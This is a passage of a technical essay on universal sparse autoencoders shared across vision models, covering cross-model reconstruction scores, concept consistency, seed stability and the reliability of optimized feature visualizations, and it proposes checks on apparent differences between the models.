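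The concepts may not be unique to DinoV2. Low entropy means that SigLIP and ViT rarely activate the same entry, but they could represent perspective with a different one. If training had failed to align DinoV2's entry for converging lines with SigLIP's, the code would contain two entries for the same concept, and each would look specific to its own model. Comparing the heatmaps of low-entropy entries across models would reveal such pairs.

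## How to check that a difference between images is a difference between models

Suppose the images for concept k show wide arcs for DinoV2 and small, tight curls for SigLIP. At least three explanations fit:

- Both models have a concept of curves, and DinoV2's version favours larger ones.
- Entry k stands for curves in DinoV2 but for something else, such as curly hair, in SigLIP.
- Both models respond to curves of either size, and the optimizer happened to settle on different ones.

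The trained autoencoder and real photographs can show whether entry k means the same thing in both models. Ruling out the optimizer as the cause of a difference between the images takes further experiments on those images.

### Reconstructing one model's activations from another's code

If the models share a code, then a code computed from SigLIP's activations should let DinoV2's dictionary rebuild DinoV2's activations for the same image. Thasarathan and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of determination:

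R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

A stands for the original activations, Â for the reconstruction and Ā for the mean activation. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for predicting the mean every time, and negative for anything worse. If the squared distances from the mean add up to 100 and the squared errors add up to 39, R² is 0.61.

On ImageNet the USAE scores 0.61 for SigLIP, 0.77 for DinoV2 and 0.59 for ViT. Separately trained SAEs average about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, so sharing a code loses little of the variance for DinoV2 and roughly a tenth of it for each of the other two. The cross-model scores are lower but all positive, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as evidence of shared features.

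Zhu and Luo report averages for the same three models. They also tested SPARC, a later method that Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) introduced for training a shared code.

| Method | R² within a model | R² across models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.71 | not applicable |
| USAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |

A cross-model score of 0.20 leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, and some of that loss may be unavoidable. If ViT's activations contain no information about the slope of a surface, a code computed from them can't reconstruct that information in DinoV2's activations.

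R² also averages over the whole code, so it can't show whether a single index is reliable. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026), which Fel co-wrote, distinguishes translation from concept consistency. Translation, which USAE training rewards, means that one model's code can reconstruct another model's activations. Concept consistency means that the same index marks the same concept in both models.

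Translation can succeed without consistency. For example, every model's dictionary might have entries for "red", "round" and "red and round", with the direction for "red and round" equal to the sum of the other two. On a picture of a tomato, DinoV2's encoder might activate "red" and "round" while SigLIP's activates only "red and round". The two codes give the same reconstruction in every model but share no active index. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that translation and consistency are equivalent when each model reconstructs itself perfectly and different codes always decode to different activations. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions violates the second condition, although sparsity reduces the ambiguity. In their experiments, training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

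Good reconstruction also does not show that a concept is interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs on DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP. A language model explained each concept using captions of image patches and the concept's activation on each patch. A language model then used the explanation to predict the concept's activations on other images, and the concept's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Standard measures, including R² and sparsity, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

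Checking a single index therefore requires evidence about that index. The co-fire proportion provides some, and two existing tests could be adapted to provide more. Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most activate an entry in one model, then asked which of two sets of images came from the matching entry in another model. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for entries with good alignment scores as for entries trained without any alignment. If this test were used for the curves concept, the wrong set should come from a similar entry, such as one for circles, because curves are too easy to tell from grass. The language-model test could also be used across models, by checking whether an explanation written from DinoV2's activations predicts SigLIP's.

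### Forcing the models to use the same entries

In a USAE, each encoder keeps its own K highest scores, so two models can activate different entries for the same patch. SPARC adds up the models' scores for each entry and uses the entries with the K highest sums for every model. Each model keeps its own scores for those entries, with negative scores set to zero. Suppose K = 1, and three models score "curves" at 6, 1 and 2 and "grass" at 3, 4 and 5. A USAE would activate "curves" in the first model and "grass" in the other two. SPARC would activate "grass" in all three, because its scores add up to 12 and those for "curves" add up to 9.

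Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the USAE with SPARC on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using one vector per encoder for each image or caption. With the USAE, 45.3% of the 8,192 entries were active in all three encoders, compared with 84.4% with SPARC. SPARC's remaining entries were inactive in all three. They also collected the labels of the 50 images that most activated each entry in each encoder, and measured how much the label counts overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.22 for the USAE and 0.80 for SPARC.

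This comparison probably overstates SPARC's advantage. The USAE in the test fitted one of its three encoders badly, reconstructing DINO's own activations with an R² of only 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original paper. SPARC's selection rule also produces some of the agreement by itself. An entry can be active only on images for which the shared selection picked it, so every encoder's top 50 images come from the same pool. Shared selection gave an overlap of 0.73 even without training on cross-model reconstruction, while cross-model training with separate selection gave 0.26.

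SPARC's selection rule would also complicate optimizing images, because whether entry k is active in DinoV2 depends on the other models' scores for the same image. Optimizing an image for DinoV2 alone would require either running every model at each step or using DinoV2's score from before the selection.

Zhu and Luo object that the separate dictionaries in USAE and SPARC tie each concept to one model's biases, so other models can't reuse it. Their gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE) passes the activations of all models through one encoder. A learned gate then divides the entries between a shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model. The shared dictionary alone reaches an R² of about 0.54.

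The objection has less force for coordinated activation maximization, because the technique compares model-specific versions of a concept. GB-SAE's training also penalizes differences in how strongly the models activate a common entry, so it might remove some of the differences a researcher wants to see. SPARC and GB-SAE both illustrate their concepts with real images, so they don't show whether tighter alignment would change optimized images.

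Work on vision-language models gives another reason to keep separate dictionaries. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings and matched entries that were active together. The image and text entries for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If one dictionary direction has to represent two directions with cosine similarity ρ, the best choice lies halfway between them and misses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, which is 21% for baseball. Two vision models may differ more or less than images and text do, but a USAE avoids this loss because each model has its own direction for entry k.

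### Concepts that separate training does not find

Joint training might create a concept that a model would not otherwise appear to have. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each model and paired its dictionary directions one to one with those of the USAE. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found that 23% of the concepts matched for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT. Randomly drawn directions gave no matches.

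The paper interprets the low overlap as a sign that universal training discovers concepts that separate training may miss. This is plausible because an SAE trained on one model has limited space, and may leave out a concept that contributes little to reconstructing that model's activations but helps reconstruct all three models' activations. Joint training may instead impose some concepts, by pushing one model's encoder to use a dictionary entry that mostly helps reconstruct the other models' activations.

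Both readings need to be checked against a comparison between two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that language-model SAEs with 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features across seeds, and that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than an older design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more stability in GPT-2 with 16,384 entries, where the average feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs. If ordinary SAEs on SigLIP matched each other only 30% of the time, a 23% overlap with the USAE would be little evidence about the effect of joint training.

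Even when a feature has no match, its concept may still be present. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that did not reappear still spanned much the same region of activation space from run to run, but each run divided it differently. For example, a direction that mixes five perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, about 0.45, with each of them. Under the 0.5 threshold it would count as unmatched, even though the five together describe it completely.

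The 1,000 concepts that co-fire most often are the most suitable for visualization. Their average cosine similarity with the separate SAEs was somewhat reassuring, at 0.65 for DinoV2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also found shared structure without joint training. It broke down the image similarities of each of 162 vision models separately, then matched the resulting dimensions. People found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones.

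Before relying on a pair of images, a researcher could therefore look up entry k's closest match in each model's separate SAE. A close match in all three makes it unlikely that the concept is an artifact of joint training. Lee and colleagues' procedure would avoid using the USAE's numbering at all, because it would pair entries from the separate SAEs according to when they are active.

### What the optimizer can add

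Even with a sound index, an optimized image may activate a concept in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) tested this on Inception-V1, an older convolutional network. They used the 2017 Fourier method to make images for its output classes, then compared each layer's activations with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. An image can therefore activate the "cat" unit even though most of the network processes it very differently from a photograph of a cat.

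Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside real examples.

The layer-by-layer result may not hold for MACO or vision transformers, but the test would be easy to repeat on a USAE concept, using photographs that strongly activate the concept in place of photographs from a class. If DinoV2's image for a concept passed and SigLIP's failed, the visible difference could come from SigLIP's image alone. Even if both passed, the difference might not reflect one between the models, because Geirhos and colleagues regard passing their test as necessary but not sufficient.

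Some aspects of an image come from the method more than the model. *VITAL* (2025) reports highly repetitive patterns from both MACO and the Fourier method, so repeated motifs are weak evidence about a concept. When one entry responds to two things, the optimizer can also produce either one, as with the tennis courts and balls in DINOv3. Similarly, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows a park-bench SAE feature that also responds to patches of grass.

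Of the published differences, DinoV2's larger patterns most need this kind of scrutiny. At least three parts of the setup could contribute to this difference, though these are inferences, since Thasarathan and colleagues do not test the effects of these parts.

- **Token interpolation.** DinoV2 uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, which the USAE setup resizes to 14 × 14. Resizing blends neighbouring tokens and may weaken the signal from a small curve more than from a large one.
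- **Input size.** A curve 56 pixels across takes up a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel input but only an eighth of a 448-pixel one. If the networks received inputs of different sizes, their preferred patterns would fill different shares of the picture.
- **Cropping.** Larger crops tend to produce larger patterns, so a difference in crop size between the models would have a similar effect.

Interpolation is the hardest explanation to rule out. It also affects the heatmaps, so DinoV2's stronger response to large curves in real photographs does not exclude it. One solution is to give DinoV2 a 196 × 196 copy of each image, which yields a 14 × 14 grid without interpolation. The lower resolution would change the activations somewhat, so the USAE might need retraining.

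### Proposed checks on the images

The following checks are proposals and do not come from the USAE paper.

The simplest check is to make perhaps ten images per model from different random starts, using the same ten starts and the same settings for every model. A researcher could then mix the images from two models, remove the labels and ask people to sort them into two groups. If people do no better than chance, the difference in the original pair was probably an accident. Doing better would show that the difference is stable, though it could still come from a setting that every run shares. Repeating the runs with other crop sizes would test one such setting.

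A more informative check is to feed each optimized image to all three models and read entry k before TopK. Raw activations are hard to compare between models, so the table below, which uses invented numbers, shows each model's responses divided by its response to the image optimized for it.

| Image optimized for | Response of DinoV2 | Response of SigLIP | Response of ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
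| SigLIP | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ViT | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

SigLIP and ViT respond almost as strongly to each other's images as to their own, so any visible difference between those two images has little effect on either model and probably comes from the optimizer. DinoV2's image activates the concept only weakly in SigLIP and ViT, but DinoV2 still responds well to their images. This would fit DinoV2 responding to small curves but more strongly to large ones.

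The low values could also arise because entry k means something narrower in SigLIP and ViT, or because DinoV2's image depends on faint details that activate the entry only in DinoV2, as an adversarial example does. One could test the effect of size by shrinking DinoV2's image to half its size and measuring the responses again. If SigLIP's response rose from 0.30 to 0.80, size would explain most of the gap. If it stayed low, photographs of large curves could show whether SigLIP responds weakly to large curves in general or only to DinoV2's rendering of them.

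High values also need a control. If SigLIP's "curves" entry also responded at 0.85 to an image made for keypads, its response of 0.85 to ViT's curves image would mean little. Even with a good control, high values show only that the two models respond to the same images, which might share some property other than curves.

A researcher could test the scale difference without an optimizer by taking photographs of curved objects, resizing each object from 16 to 128 pixels across against the same background, and recording entry k in each model. The researcher would then compare the size at which each model's response peaks, because that size does not depend on how large the model's activations are overall. If DinoV2 peaked at 64 pixels and the others at 32 across many objects, and DinoV2's peak stayed there without token interpolation, the scale difference would very likely be a difference between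 the models.

The researcher also needs to retrain the USAE with another seed. Thasarathan and colleagues list sensitivity to training settings as a limitation when more models are added, and they searched over settings to find a good configuration. Retraining would give the concepts new numbers, so the researcher would first have to find the curves concept again from its photographs. If DinoV2's curves were larger in one trained USAE and not in the next, the difference would come from the autoencoder.

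### What a comparison adds if the checks pass

A viewer who sees images from only one model cannot tell whether large curves are part of the concept or peculiar to that model. Images from a second model provide a comparison. R² and co-fire counts measure how much two models agree, while coordinated images can suggest how they differ, such as in the size of curves they respond to most strongly, and give researchers a specific hypothesis to test. This could be especially useful for widely shared concepts. Mahner and colleagues found that architecture, training objective and training data did not explain which dimensions were universal, but those factors might still affect how each model represents a universal dimension.

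Any such finding would apply only to the final layer, which Thasarathan and colleagues name as another limitation. Two models could have similar concepts in the final layer but quite different ones in earlier layers, or the reverse. They also list as a limitation the small share of concepts they could not interpret, which may still mix several features or may be useful to the models but hard for people to understand. A difference in one of these concepts could pass every check and still be impossible to describe.
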